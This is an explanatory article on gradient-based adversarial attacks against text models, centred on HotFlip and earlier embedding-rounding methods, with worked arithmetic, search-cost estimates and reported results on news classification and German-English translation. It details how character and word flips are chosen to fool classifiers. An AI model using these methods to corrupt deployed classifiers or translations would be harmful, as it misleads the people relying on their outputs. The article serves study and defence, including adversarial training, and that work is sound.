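# HotFlip and Related Gradient Attacks on Text Models, and the Cost of Their Search

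## How a text model turns words into numbers, and what an attack on it must search

HotFlip is a method for changing a text classifier's prediction by replacing a few characters or words in its input. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, tried it on a neural network that sorts news stories into four topics. The network classified a story about the South African township of Soweto marking its 100th birthday "in a mood of optimism" as World, with 57% confidence. After the attack replaced the "d" in "mood" with a "P", the network classified the story as Science/Technology, with 95% confidence.

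HotFlip and related attacks use the gradient to choose such replacements. The gradient is a set of numbers produced by the same calculation used to train neural networks. With it, finding one promising replacement takes little computation, but finding several that work together takes far more, and much of the later research has focused on reducing that amount.

### From text to vectors

A neural network computes with numbers, so a program first cuts the text into units called tokens. A token may be a character, a whole word or a piece of a word. The network in the Soweto example worked on characters, while today's large language models mostly work on pieces of words. A common way to choose the pieces is byte-pair encoding, which the University of Washington's *Tokenization* (2026) describes. The method starts with single characters, finds the pair of neighbouring tokens that occurs most often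 in a body of text, and adds the joined pair as a new token. It repeats the last two steps until there are as many tokens as the designer wants. Because the method chooses pairs by frequency, the pieces can look odd. In an example from CMU's lecture slides (2026), "123" is a single token but "927" splits into "92" and "7".

A model's vocabulary is its fixed set of tokens, and |V| is the size of that set. Each token has an index. In the textbook chapter *Transformers*, for example, the words "thanks for all the" become the indices 5, 4000, 10532 and 2224. These indices are only labels (token 5 need not resemble token 6), so the model uses each one to look up a row in a table called the embedding matrix, E. The table has |V| rows, and each row is a vector of d numbers learned in training. For Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model, the online tutorial *Embeddings* gives about 248,320 rows of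 1,024 numbers, which is about 254 million numbers and about 30% of the whole model.

A toy vocabulary of three words with d = 2 is enough to follow the arithmetic:

| Token | One-hot vector | Row of E |
|---|---|---|
| good | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0) |
| fine | (0, 1, 0) | (0.6, 0.2) |
| dull | (0, 0, 1) | (−0.8, 0.3) |

The middle column shows another way to write a token: a one-hot vector, with a 1 at the token's own position and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying a one-hot vector by E gives the same result as looking up the row. For "fine",

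$$(0,1,0)\,E = 0\cdot(1,\,0) + 1\cdot(0.6,\,0.2) + 0\cdot(-0.8,\,0.3) = (0.6,\,0.2).$$

In practice, software fetches the row without doing the multiplication. The multiplication matters for an attack because it has derivatives. An index can take only whole values, but the entries of a one-hot vector can in theory vary smoothly, so an attacker can calculate how the model's output would respond to small changes in them.

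### Loss, gradient and the two passes

The loss is a number that measures how badly the model does on an input x whose true label is y. For a classifier it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to y. If that probability is 0.9 the loss is about 0.11, and if it is 0.1 the loss is about 2.3. Training adjusts the model to lower the loss. An attack leaves the model alone and adjusts the text to raise it. (An attacker who wants one particular wrong label can instead lower the loss computed for that label.)

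The gradient collects the derivatives of the loss, each of which is the rate at which the loss changes with a small change in one number. *Neural Networks and Neural Language Models*, from the same textbook, gives a small example with inputs a, b and c, where d = 2b, e = a + d and L = ce. The forward pass calculates these values in order, so a = 3, b = 1 and c = −2 give d = 2, e = 5 and L = −10. The backward pass starts at L and works back to the inputs, multiplying derivatives by the chain rule. L changes at the rate c = −2 as e changes, e changes at the rate 1 as d changes, and d changes at the rate 2 as b changes, so L changes at the rate −2 × 1 × 2 = −4 as b changes. Raising b to 1.01 therefore changes L to −10.04.

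A backward pass through a large network works the same way, with many more steps. According to *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015), computing all the derivatives of a single output takes less than six times as long as computing the output itself, and typically two to three times as long. Working backwards saves time because one sweep covers every input. Working forwards would take a separate sweep for each input, according to *Automatic Differentiation of Algorithms for Machine Learning* (2014). However, the backward pass needs extra memory to store the intermediate values from the forward pass.

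In the account of training in the course slides of Georgia Tech, the backward pass ends at the input layer, which has no parameters to update. An attacker wants the derivatives at exactly that place. A text model makes this easy, since its embedding matrix is itself something to train and ordinary training already carries the gradient back as far as the embedding vectors. From there to the one-hot vectors is a single step. Write g for the gradient of the loss J with respect to the embedding vector at some position, and $E_v$ for the row of token v. Nudging entry v of the one-hot vector by a tiny amount ε adds ε$E_v$ to the embedding vector, so the derivative for that entry is

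$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial x_v} = E_v \cdot g,$$

the products of matching coordinates, added up. Nothing in this requires token v to be in the text. The attacker gets a derivative for every token in the vocabulary at every position, all from one forward pass, one backward pass and a multiplication by E.

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021), in *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, note that taking a derivative with respect to a one-hot vector treats a discrete input as continuous, although a text cannot contain a fraction of a word. A flip, the replacement of one token by another at one position, changes one entry from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1. The derivative is reliable only for much smaller changes, so an attack that uses it gets a first-order estimate of the flip's effect on the loss.

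In the toy example, suppose that "good" stands in a film review whose true label is positive, and that the gradient of the loss at that position is g = (−1.2, 0.5). A small increase in the first coordinate would lower the loss at a rate of 1.2, and a small increase in the second would raise it at a rate of 0.5. The attacker uses HotFlip's formula to turn these two rates into a choice between "fine" and "dull".

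All of this requires access to the model's internals. Xu, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*, call an attack white-box when the attacker has the network's architecture, parameters and gradients, and black-box when the attacker can only submit inputs and observe outputs. They consider black-box attacks more practical because companies usually keep their parameters private. But anyone who downloads a model with published weights has white-box access to it.

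### Adversarial examples and counterfactuals

An adversarial example in text is an edited input that changes the model's prediction but not the true label, meaning the label a human reader would give. Without the second condition, an attacker could easily raise the loss by replacing a positive review with a negative one, and the model's new prediction would be correct.

Character flips mostly meet that condition, because people read through typos. Ebrahimi and colleagues tested this with 600 news stories that their classifier had labelled correctly. They altered half of them so that the classifier got all 300 wrong, then asked at least three crowd workers to label each story. The workers' median accuracy was 87.49% on the clean stories and 85.71% on the altered ones. This is good evidence that readers can still identify a news story's topic when a few letters are wrong, but it has little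 bearing on word flips, which are much more likely to change the meaning. The researchers point out that changing "good" to "bad" in "this was a good movie" changes the sentiment, so a model ought to change its answer too. In the toy vocabulary, switching to "fine" would probably leave a positive review positive and switching to "dull" probably would not, but the gradient contains nothing that distinguishes the two cases.

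Researchers therefore restrict word flips with automatic rules in place of a human judge, for instance by requiring that the two words have similar vectors and the same part of speech. *Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) explicitly assumes in its scoring function that the altered text has the same true label as the original. A flip that changes the meaning can therefore still count as a success if the rules allow it.

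A counterfactual is a close relation with a different purpose. It answers the question of how an input would have to change for the prediction to be different, usually in order to explain the prediction. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Natural Language Counterfactual Generation*, define it as the text c closest to the original x on which the model f gives a desired other label y′:

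$$\arg\min_c\; dist(x,c) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(c)=y'.$$

This definition does not mention the true label. Madsen and colleagues also require a counterfactual's true label to differ from the original's. They illustrate the difference with an invented review that praises "the year's best and most unpredictable comedy". Changing "best" to "finest" gives an adversarial example, while changing the description to "worst and least unpredictable" gives a counterfactual. *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)* (2020), which presents a method for producing such edits, similarly distinguishes edits that change a model's prediction, which serve as explanations, from edits that change the true label, which other researchers use to test models or add training data.

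In *Semantics and explanation*, Browne and Swift (2020) call counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples formally equivalent, and locate the difference in what the changes mean. This seems about right for estimating how much computation a search needs. A program can check whether f(c) = y′ but not what a reader would think, so it searches for anything that fits the looser definition, which sets no condition on the true label. A method that finds counterfactuals faster should also find adversarial examples faster, provided that enough of what it finds meets the requirement on meaning.

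### The size of the search

Take a text of 30 tokens and a vocabulary of 30,000. Each position could hold any of 29,999 other tokens, which makes 899,970 single flips, or about 900,000. With the vocabulary of Qwen3.5 the figure would be about 7.4 million. For k flips at different positions, the attacker can choose the positions in $\binom{30}{k}$ ways and fill them in $29{,}999^k$ ways:

| Flips | Different texts | Time at 1,000 texts a second |
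|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.0 × 10⁵ | 15 minutes |
| 2 | 3.9 × 10¹¹ | 12 years |
| 3 | 1.1 × 10¹⁷ | 3.5 million years |

The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of flips. For a text of W words with T possible replacements each, Yoo and colleagues give the total as (T + 1)^W − 1, which here is about 2 × 10¹³⁴.

Shortening the list of replacements helps a lot when the attack makes only a few flips. If each word has ten permitted substitutes, from a thesaurus or perhaps a sentiment lexicon (a list of words marked as positive or negative), the 30-token text has 300 single flips and 43,500 pairs, and a computer can try them all. But if the attack may flip any number of the 30 tokens, there are still about 1.7 × 10³¹ combinations, too many to try.

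To avoid searching every combination of flips, attacks usually build the set one flip at a time. Greedy search scores every possible single flip, keeps the best resulting text, and repeats from that text until the prediction changes or the budget runs out. Beam search keeps the best b texts at each step, so it can keep a flip that scores second-best at first but may work better combined with later flips. Greedy search is beam search with b = 1. Neither method is guaranteed to find the best combination.

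Yoo and colleagues measured how a wider beam affects an attack's success rate and the number of model queries it needs. They attacked BERT-base, a language model from 2018, on 1,000 restaurant and business reviews from Yelp. Replacement words came from three sources: neighbours in a set of word vectors, and the lexical databases HowNet and WordNet. The table gives the success rate, which is the share of attacked texts whose prediction changed as intended, with the average number of queries per text in brackets.

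| Search | Word vectors | HowNet | WordNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy (b = 1) | 39.5% (810) | 93.2% (3,668) | 63.2% (1,480) |
| Beam, b = 4 | 42.0% (2,857) | 95.0% (10,766) | 65.9% (5,033) |
| Beam, b = 8 | 42.7% (5,546) | 95.6% (19,810) | 67.3% (9,674) |

Increasing b from 1 to 8 took five to seven times as many queries and raised the success rate by two to four percentage points. With the search algorithm held fixed, changing the source of words and its accompanying rules shifted the success rate by more than fifty points. A high success rate may therefore come from an effective search or just from a permissive list of replacements, and comparisons between attacks mean little unless the lists and rules match.

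These were black-box searches over short lists of substitutes. A greedy search over the whole vocabulary for three flips in the 30-token text would run the model about 2.7 million times. With the beam width of 10 that Ebrahimi and colleagues used, the search would need about 19 million runs: 900,000 for the first flip and 9 million for each of the next two. Nearly all of those runs would test flips the search then discards. Gradient attacks save time on these flips by estimating their effect without running the model on the changed text.

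## Before HotFlip, 2016 to 2018: moving a word's vector and rounding to the nearest word

The first gradient attacks on text borrowed their methods from attacks on image classifiers. A standard image attack is the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues published in 2014. It calculates the derivative of the loss for every pixel, then shifts every pixel by the same small amount ε, up if the derivative is positive and down if it is negative:

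$$x^* = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x J).$$

This takes one forward pass and one backward pass. A pixel can take almost any brightness, so the result is still an image.

An attacker can shift a word's embedding vector in the same way as a pixel's brightness. The shifted vector almost never equals a row of the embedding matrix, so it matches no word. To get text back, the attacker replaces each shifted vector with the nearest row, a step called nearest-neighbour rounding.

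### Rounding in the toy vocabulary

In the toy example, "good" has the vector (1, 0) and the gradient there is (−1.2, 0.5). The attacker multiplies the gradient by a step size, adds the result to the vector and looks for the nearest word:

| Step | Moved vector | Distance to "good" | Distance to "fine" | Distance to "dull" | Rounds to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | (0.88, 0.05) | 0.13 | 0.32 | 1.70 | good |
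| 0.2 | (0.76, 0.10) | 0.26 | 0.19 | 1.57 | fine |
| 1.0 | (−0.20, 0.50) | 1.30 | 0.85 | 0.63 | dull |

With a step of 0.1, rounding returns the original text, so the attacker has wasted a forward and a backward pass. Repeating the step from the same text would give the same gradient and the same result. The attacker could take a second step from the moved vector instead, but would then be calculating the gradient for an input that no text produces.

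A step of 0.2 does change the text, but to "fine". The derivative $E_v \cdot g$ is 1.11 for "dull" and −0.62 for "fine", so "dull" ranks higher by the gradient. Rounding still picks "fine" because that word is closest to where the vector stopped. Reaching "dull" takes a step of more than about 0.9, and the gradient is least reliable over such long steps.

### Papernot and colleagues: matching the direction

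Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*, found a way to choose a replacement without moving the vector first. They attacked a recurrent network, which reads a text one word at a time and carries an internal state from each word to the next. To compute derivatives through this loop, they unfolded it into a sequence of copies of the network, one per word, and applied the chain rule.

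Their algorithm picks a word in the text and calculates J, the derivative of the predicted class's score with respect to each coordinate of that word's vector x. It then searches the dictionary D for the word z that solves

$$\arg\min_{z\in D}\;\lVert \mathrm{sgn}(x-z)-\mathrm{sgn}(J)\rVert.$$

As the replacement, the algorithm picks the word whose vector has the most coordinates that differ from the original's in the direction that lowers the score. It swaps that word in, runs the model, and moves on to another word in the text if the prediction has not changed.

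The replacement is always a real word, so there is no rounding error. But the rule uses only the signs of the changes and of the gradient. In the toy vocabulary, "fine" and "dull" both have a lower first coordinate than "good" and a higher second one. Both changes are in the direction the gradient gives, so the rule scores the two words equally. Exact ties should be rarer with the real network's 128 coordinates, but the rule still ignores how far each coordinate moves and how much it affects the network's output.

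The network classified film reviews as positive or negative, and its dictionary held 10,000 words. The attack made it misclassify all of the roughly 2,000 reviews it had been trained on, changing an average of 9.18 words per review out of an average of 71.06. Before the attack, the network classified all of these reviews correctly but only 78.21% of unseen reviews, so the result may not carry over to new text. In one example, "I wouldn't rent this one even on dollar rental night" became "Excellent wouldn't rent this one even on dollar rental night". A reader would still take this as a bad review but would notice that the sentence is ungrammatical. Papernot and colleagues left grammar to future work.

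Their algorithm does not specify which word to change first. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2018) implemented the rule in *Greedy Attack and Gumbel Attack*, choosing positions at random and taking replacements from the 500 most frequent words. They rated its efficiency high and its success rate low. The random positions probably explain some of the low success rate, since many words in a review have little effect on its classification.

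### Gong and colleagues: moving every word, then rounding

Gong, Wang and colleagues (2018) gave nearest-neighbour rounding its fullest test in *Adversarial Texts with Gradient Methods*, which appeared a month after HotFlip. They attacked convolutional networks, which look for short patterns of neighbouring words, on IMDB film reviews and on Reuters news stories sorted into two or five topics. They used ready-made GloVe word vectors, which cover about 2.2 million tokens with 300 numbers each.

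Gong and colleagues measured the classifier's accuracy twice, on the moved vectors and again on the text they got by rounding, which shows how much of the attack the rounding undid. On unaltered IMDB reviews the classifier was right 87.9% of the time. With the fast gradient sign method the figures were:

| ε | Accuracy on moved vectors | Accuracy after rounding |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 12.1% | 13.3% |
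| 0.35 | 12.1% | 19.9% |
| 0.30 | 12.1% | 40.7% |
| 0.25 | 12.1% | 67.7% |

The moved vectors lowered accuracy by the same amount at all four settings, but at ε = 0.25 rounding restored nearly three quarters of the lost accuracy. The effect was larger on the two-topic Reuters data, where rounding at that setting raised accuracy from 1.5% to 96.8%, compared with 98.5% on the original stories. Gong and colleagues call rounding a "strong denoising process", and they hoped it would leave most words unchanged while letting a few important ones change.

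The sign method is poorly suited to this. It shifts every coordinate with a non-zero derivative by ε, so a word with 300 such coordinates moves a distance of ε√300, which is 4.3 at ε = 0.25 and 6.9 at ε = 0.40. Important and unimportant words move equally far, so a step long enough to change one word is likely to change many. In the three examples Gong and colleagues print for this method, between 9% and 20% of the words changed. In one review, "but still gives you an eerie feeling" became "but not gives you considered unnerving feeling".

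Gong and colleagues got better texts from DeepFool, an image attack that repeatedly estimates the shortest path to the boundary between two classes and then goes slightly past it. A factor controls how far past the boundary it goes. This factor is typically about 1.02 for images, but Gong and colleagues needed 20 to 50 for the attack to survive rounding to the nearest word. Even at 50, the classifier got 64.2% of the IMDB reviews right. Some successful attacks replaced only one word, as when "sooooooo cliché" became "sooooooo TahitiNut".

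Gong and colleagues expected rounding to favour related words, because words with similar meanings tend to have nearby vectors. Opposites can have nearby vectors too, since they appear in similar sentences. *TextBugger* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of "worst" and "better", which are close neighbours in some sets of word vectors. Even a related word can change what a text means. In another of Gong and colleagues' examples, an attack that used the gradient itself instead of its signs changed a reviewer's score from "4/10" to "7/10".

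Rounding also adds to the computation. For a 400-word review, the longest that Gong and colleagues used, an exact search would mean comparing 400 moved vectors with 2.2 million rows, which is 880 million distance calculations. The search was the slowest part of their method, and they used an approximate version because an exact one was almost impractical. They suggest that a smaller set of vectors trained for the task might help.

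Rounding did poorly in later comparisons. Li and colleagues tested it on three classifiers and two sets of film reviews, and it succeeded on 25.0% to 41.1% of texts with the sign method and on 23.9% to 35.2% with DeepFool. Their own attack succeeded on 80.2% to 95.2%, but it could also misspell words, so rounding does not explain the whole gap.

Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2020), in *Elephant in the Room*, compared the quality of the altered texts at roughly similar levels of damage. They used BLEU, a measure of word overlap that runs from 0 to 100, on Yelp reviews of up to 50 tokens. With attacks tuned to bring a recurrent classifier's accuracy down from 96.8% to somewhere between 80% and 89%, the scores were:

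| Attack | Accuracy under attack | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Sign method with rounding | 88.7% | 15.4 |
| Plain gradient with rounding | 83.9% | 7.6 |
| DeepFool with rounding | 86.8% | 13.4 |
| Rounding, then one flip at a time | 83.8% | 48.3 |
| HotFlip | 80.3% | 85.6 |

The fourth row is a 2019 method by Tsai and colleagues, which uses rounding only to propose replacements, then makes them one by one, starting with the most vulnerable words. It kept far more of the original text than the attacks that replace everything at once, but much less than HotFlip. So changing too many words at once was a large part of the problem, and the choice of replacements probably was too. *Grey-box Adversarial Attack And Defence For Sentiment Classification* (2021) similarly attributes the "word-salad outputs" of Gong and colleagues' method to treating all tokens as equally vulnerable. This explanation fits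 the averages, but it fits the one-word DeepFool examples less well.

### Noise that never becomes text

Another group of researchers left the moved vectors unrounded. They wanted to train better classifiers, and a classifier can be trained on vectors that don't belong to any word.

Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, join all the word vectors of a text into one long vector and calculate the gradient g of the loss with respect to it. They then add the noise

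$$r = \varepsilon\,\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert},$$

which has length ε and points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The classifier learns to give the right label both with and without the noise. Miyato and colleagues also rescale the embeddings to a fixed spread, because otherwise the classifier could learn very long vectors that make the noise negligible. A variant called virtual adversarial training looks for the noise that most changes the classifier's output, whatever the true label, and so can also use unlabelled texts.

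On IMDB reviews, the error rate fell from 7.39% to 6.21% with the basic method and to 5.91% with the virtual one. Random noise helped less, giving 7.20% with labelled reviews alone and 6.78% with unlabelled ones added. Miyato and colleagues explain that a random direction in a space with many dimensions is nearly perpendicular to the gradient, so moving along it barely changes the loss. In *Word Embedding Perturbation for Sentence Classification*, Zhang and Yang (2018) report gains of only 0.1 to 0.4 percentage points from a similar method on six smaller tasks.

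The training also changed the embeddings. Without it, "bad" was the third-nearest neighbour of "good", and with it "bad" dropped to 19th. Miyato and colleagues did not offer the method as a defence, since the noisy vectors match no words and a real attacker would have to submit words. (Ebrahimi and colleagues later compared it with training on actual flips.)

The noise is also hard to read. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text*, addressed this by building it out of directions that lead to real words. For a word with vector e, the direction to vocabulary word k, whose row in the embedding matrix is $E_k$, is

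$$d_k = \frac{E_k - e}{\lVert E_k - e\rVert},$$

and the noise is a weighted sum of these directions, $r = \sum_k \alpha_k d_k$. Each weight $\alpha_k$ is proportional to how fast the loss rises as the vector moves towards word k. Calculating directions between all pairs of words would be too slow, so Sato and colleagues use only the ten nearest neighbours of each word.

A large positive weight now means that moving one word towards another would raise the loss. In a positive review, the strongest direction from "better" led to "worse". In a system that detects grammatical errors, the strongest direction from a wrongly used "practise" led to "play", the correct word. Sato and colleagues found that the word that best matched Miyato and colleagues' noise at the same place was "UNFORTUNETELY".

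The error rate with the restriction was lower than with unrestricted noise on four of five datasets and slightly higher on the fifth. On IMDB it was 6.08%, against 6.12% for unrestricted noise in the same code. Sato and colleagues also turned some of the noise into real attacks by making the word replacement with the largest weight. Changing "this sorry movie" to "that sorry movie" switched one prediction from negative to positive.

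In *Interpretable Adversarial Training for Text*, however, Barham and Feizi (2019) found that the moved vectors usually remained closer to the original word than to any other, so rounding would restore the original text. This is to be expected, because noise of length 5, spread evenly over a 239-word review (the IMDB average), moves each word by about 0.3, while one of Miyato and colleagues' rescaled vectors is typically about 16 long. Barham and Feizi also point out that Sato and colleagues' weights can be negative, which moves a word away from a neighbour, and that the sum can mix several neighbours. Barham and Feizi's own version moves a word towards only one neighbour and leaves most words unchanged, but it too usually stops before reaching the neighbour.

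Stopping short of the new word does no harm in training, but an attacker has to switch to it completely, and Sato and colleagues' weights do not measure the effect of the full switch. In the toy example, the loss rises at a rate of 1.30 per unit of distance towards "fine" and 1.27 towards "dull", so "fine" gets the larger weight. But "dull" is about four times as far away, so if the slope held for the whole distance, switching to "dull" would raise the loss about four times as much as switching to "fine". Rounding does complete the switch, but a short step rounds back to the original word, and the word a longer step reaches depends on where the step stops. Researchers later searching for universal triggers, token sequences that change the prediction on many inputs, found that gradient steps with rounding converged more slowly than scoring the flips directly.

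## HotFlip, 2017 to 2018: scoring every flip with one gradient

HotFlip scores each flip as a complete switch from one token to another, so the attacker doesn't have to move a vector and then round it to a token. Ebrahimi and colleagues released the method in 2017 and presented it in July 2018 at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. The score is the difference between two entries of the gradient. One forward and one backward pass produce the entries for every possible flip in a text.

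### The score of a flip

Joining the one-hot vectors of a text's tokens gives one long vector x. Ebrahimi and colleagues represent flipping the token at position i from a to b as a vector, here written δ, with −1 at entry a of that position, +1 at entry b of that position and 0 everywhere else. Adding δ to x gives the vector for the flipped text.

The directional derivative is the rate at which the loss J changes as x moves in the direction of δ. To calculate it, the attacker multiplies the gradient by δ entry by entry and adds up the products. The zeros in δ remove all but two of them:

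$$\nabla_x J\cdot\delta = \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_{i,b}} - \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_{i,a}}.$$

This difference is HotFlip's score, a first-order estimate of how much the flip raises the loss. The estimate would be exact if the loss changed at a constant rate from x to x + δ, but in a real network the rate varies. The attacker calculates the score for every position i and token b, then takes the flip with the highest score.

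In the toy example, the gradient for the one-hot vector of "good" has the entries −1.2 for "good", −0.62 for "fine" and 1.11 for "dull". The two possible flips score as follows:

| Flip | δ | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| good → fine | (−1, 1, 0) | −0.62 − (−1.2) | 0.58 |
| good → dull | (−1, 0, 1) | 1.11 − (−1.2) | 2.31 |

Suppose the classifier gave the review a 0.9 probability of being positive, which is a loss of about 0.11. Switching to "fine" should raise the loss to about 0.69, lowering the probability to about 0.50. Switching to "dull" should raise the loss to about 2.42, lowering the probability to about 0.09, and the classifier would call the review negative.

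Subtracting the original token's entry doesn't change the ranking of replacements at one position, because the attacker subtracts the same number from each, but it matters when comparing flips at different positions. If a replacement has an entry of 3.0 and the original token has an entry of 2.9, the flip should raise the loss by only 0.1.

The score also has an equivalent form in terms of embeddings. Since each entry of the one-hot gradient is a row of E multiplied by $g_i$, the embedding gradient at position i, the difference between two entries is

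$$E_b\cdot g_i - E_a\cdot g_i = (E_b - E_a)\cdot g_i,$$

the new vector minus the old one, times the gradient. For "fine" this is (−0.4, 0.2) · (−1.2, 0.5) = 0.48 + 0.10 = 0.58, and for "dull" it is (−1.8, 0.3) · (−1.2, 0.5) = 2.16 + 0.15 = 2.31. HotFlip's score is the slope that Sato and colleagues measured, multiplied by the distance to the new word, so "dull" now comes out far ahead.

Michel, Li and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, used the embedding form to attack translation systems. They point out that multiplying the embedding matrix once by the gradients at all positions scores every flip. This takes no more computation than the last step of the model's forward pass, which scores every vocabulary word as a possible output. They also found that their attacks worked better when they replaced each number in the gradient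 with its sign. In the toy example, this changes the gradient to (−1, 1) and the scores to 0.6 for "fine" and 2.1 for "dull". Papernot and colleagues' rule could not separate the two words because it also reduced the difference between the word vectors to signs.

The loss in the formula can also come from something other than a classifier. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) applies the formula to distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model on text that another model has written. It uses the student's error on a test set after training on the text as the loss. The method estimates how much each possible replacement of each token would raise that error, makes the replacement with the largest estimated increase, and repeats. Apart from the loss, the method is the same as HotFlip with greedy search.

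### Inserting and deleting characters

Ebrahimi and colleagues mainly attacked models that read each word as a row of characters, with blanks filling up the short words. An insertion is then a chain of flips. To turn "past" into "pas!t", the attacker flips the fourth character from "t" to "!" and the fifth from a blank to "t". The attacker chooses only the "!", since the spelling of the word determines every flip after it. A deletion moves the characters after it to the left, so turning "actor" into "actr" flips the fourth character from "o" to "r" and the fifth from "r" to a blank. HotFlip scores an insertion or deletion by adding up the scores of its flips.

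Edits near the start of a long word need longer chains of flips, which would give them an advantage. HotFlip corrects for this by dividing the total by the L2 norm of the vector δ. A chain of N flips puts N entries of −1 and N entries of +1 in δ, so its norm is √(2N).

Deleting the first letter of "lowered", for example, takes seven flips, so HotFlip divides their total score by √14, or about 3.74. It divides the score of a single flip by √2, or about 1.41. If the scores of the seven flips added up to 3.0 and a single flip elsewhere scored 1.2, the deletion would score 0.80 after scaling and the single flip 0.85. HotFlip would select the single flip, even though the unscaled estimate predicts a larger rise in loss from the deletion. This bias seems sensible, since a long chain of flips moves the input further and the first-order estimate is less reliable over longer distances.

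### Adding up several flips

When one flip is not enough, HotFlip uses beam search. It applies the best flips to the text, runs a new forward and backward pass on each resulting text, and scores the next flip with the new gradient. The score of a sequence is the sum of the scores of its flips. Let $\delta_1$, $\delta_2$ and $\delta_3$ be the vectors of three successive flips, $x_0$ the original text, and $x_1$ and $x_2$ the texts after one flip and after two. The sequence then scores

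$$\nabla J(x_0)\cdot\delta_1 + \nabla J(x_1)\cdot\delta_2 + \nabla J(x_2)\cdot\delta_3.$$

The search stops when the prediction changes or when the number of flips reaches a limit.

Beam search can find pairs of flips that greedy search misses. Suppose flip A scores 2.3 on the original text and flip B scores 1.9. The best second flip adds 0.4 after A but 1.5 after B. Greedy search keeps only A and reaches a total of 2.7, while a beam of two keeps both A and B and reaches 3.4.

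By the third flip, the total includes estimates for the first two flips. The attacker could replace these with the true loss after two flips, $J(x_2)$, which the forward pass on $x_2$ gives. Ebrahimi and colleagues tried this, adding only the third flip's estimate to $J(x_2)$. The success rate was almost the same, so errors carried over from earlier steps probably did little harm to the ranking.

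They also compared HotFlip with a beam search that runs the model on every possible flip. The test used 100 texts averaging 44 characters, with an alphabet of 80 characters. With a beam of 10 for HotFlip and 5 for the exhaustive search, both changed the prediction on all 100 texts.

| | 1 change | 2 changes | 3 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running every flip: share of texts | 59% | 29% | 12% |
| Running every flip: time | 10.3 s | 70.2 s | 705 s |
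| HotFlip: share of texts | 34% | 29% | 37% |
| HotFlip: time | 0.11 s | 0.93 s | 2.7 s |

Weighting the times by the shares gives an average of about 111 seconds per text for the exhaustive search and 1.3 seconds for HotFlip, so HotFlip is about 85 times faster, but it needed one more change on average. The top row also gives an idea of how often the estimate is wrong. The exhaustive search found a single flip that was enough for 59 of the texts, while HotFlip found one for only 34.

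### Attacks on news stories and translations

The main experiments used AG's News, which has 120,000 training stories and 7,600 test stories divided equally among world news, sports, business, and science and technology. In the classifier, a CharCNN-LSTM, convolutional layers detect short patterns of characters in each word and produce a vector for the word. A recurrent network called an LSTM then processes these vectors in order and predicts the topic.

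Ebrahimi and colleagues set the beam width to 10 and let the attacker change at most 10% of a story's characters, or about ten in the Soweto story, which has about 100. The attacker could change only one character per word, which made the search faster. An edit also had to produce a string outside the vocabulary, so that it would look like a typo rather than a different word.

The researchers counted an attack as successful only if the classifier chose a wrong topic with confidence at or above a set threshold. HotFlip succeeded on more than 90% of stories even at a threshold of 0.9. It changed an average of 4.1% of the characters at a threshold of 0.5 and 5.28% at 0.9. Only 30% of the altered stories had one or two changes, so the Soweto example, with a single letter changed, is among the easier cases. Greedy search did worse, especially at high confidence.

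Two controls tested how much of this success came from the gradient. Making the same number of changes at random fooled the classifier on only 2.7% of stories at a threshold of 0.5. A beam search with random numbers in place of the gradient fooled it on 6.2%. The classifier was therefore quite robust to ordinary typos, and the beam search achieved little without a useful score to guide it.

A well-chosen typo may do so much damage because the classifier's recurrent network in effect receives a different word. The researchers took the vector that the classifier's first stage produced for an altered word and looked for the real words with the nearest vectors. For "loral", made from "local", these were "moral", "Moral", "coral" and "morals". For "owered", made from "lowered", they included "powered" and "empowered". The researchers chose examples where the original word was not among the five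 nearest, so the examples don't show how often this happens. But on average, HotFlip's changes moved the word vectors much further than random changes did.

The same kind of typo lowered the crowd workers' median accuracy by less than two percentage points. At least one of the three workers chose the right topic for 98.3% of the clean stories and 98% of the altered ones. The share of stories that all three labelled correctly fell by more, 7.95 percentage points. Ebrahimi and colleagues attribute this to the drop in each worker's accuracy, but that probably isn't the whole explanation. If three workers made independent errors at the median rates, the share would fall by about four points, so the typos may have made some stories harder than the medians suggest.

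Translation systems were more fragile. The researchers trained a model that reads German character by character and writes English word by word, and they counted an attack as successful if it lowered the translation's BLEU score by a set amount. Inserting one letter to turn "Russland" into "RusslaEnd" changed the translation from "Local media blamed Russia for the incident" to "Local media were responsible for the incident". Another insertion turned "mein Land" ("my country") into "meiLn Land", and in the resulting translation the speaker wanted to fight for Chile.

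Of the successful attacks on translation, 60% needed only one change, and random changes damaged translation far more than they damaged the news classifier. The researchers suggest this is because a translation has many output words that can go wrong, while a classifier gives a single answer. The attacker mostly flipped characters in news stories and inserted them in German sentences, and it almost never deleted any when attacking translation.

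Typos still work as attacks on later language models. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) introduced Charmer, an attack that succeeded on 97% of texts in each of two tests, with fewer than two character edits on average.

### Training on flipped texts

A developer can also use HotFlip to make a classifier more robust by training it to label altered texts correctly. Running a full beam search on every training text would be very slow, so Ebrahimi and colleagues ran one forward and one backward pass on each original text, ranked all the flips, and applied the best ones at once, changing up to 20% of the characters. Even so, training took four to five times as long as usual.

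The attack's success rate fell from 98.16% against the ordinary classifier to 69.32% against the one trained on flipped texts, and the attacker needed more flips to succeed. The error rate on clean stories also fell slightly, from 8.27% to 7.65%. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, lowered the attack's success rate only to 93.59%.

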